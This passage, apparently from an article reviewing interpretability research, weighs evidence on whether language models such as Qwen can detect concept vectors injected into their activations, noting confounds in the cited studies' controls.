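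Their controls also weaken the case for detection. At many layers, an injected model was as likely to report that a different model had received an injection as that it had received one itself. Even at a layer where these rates differed, Qwen answered in 29% of coherent replies that it felt as though it had hands. Most of these tests don't isolate the cache, because the injection continued while the model wrote its answer. When Lederman and Mahowald stopped the injection at the end of the prompt, Qwen named the right concept far less often, which suggests that much of its earlier success came from the vector making it more likely to write that word.

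Other work supports the finding that models can detect injections. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, by Macar, Yang and colleagues, reports moderate detection rates and no false positives across varied prompts. But a 2026 study by Singh and colleagues, which Pearson-Vogel and colleagues discuss, found that models that pass such tests can't reliably tell a change to their hidden states from a matched change to their input text. The models may be responding to anything unusual in the context, whether it came from the text or the cache. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues haven't tested whether their model can tell the two apart.
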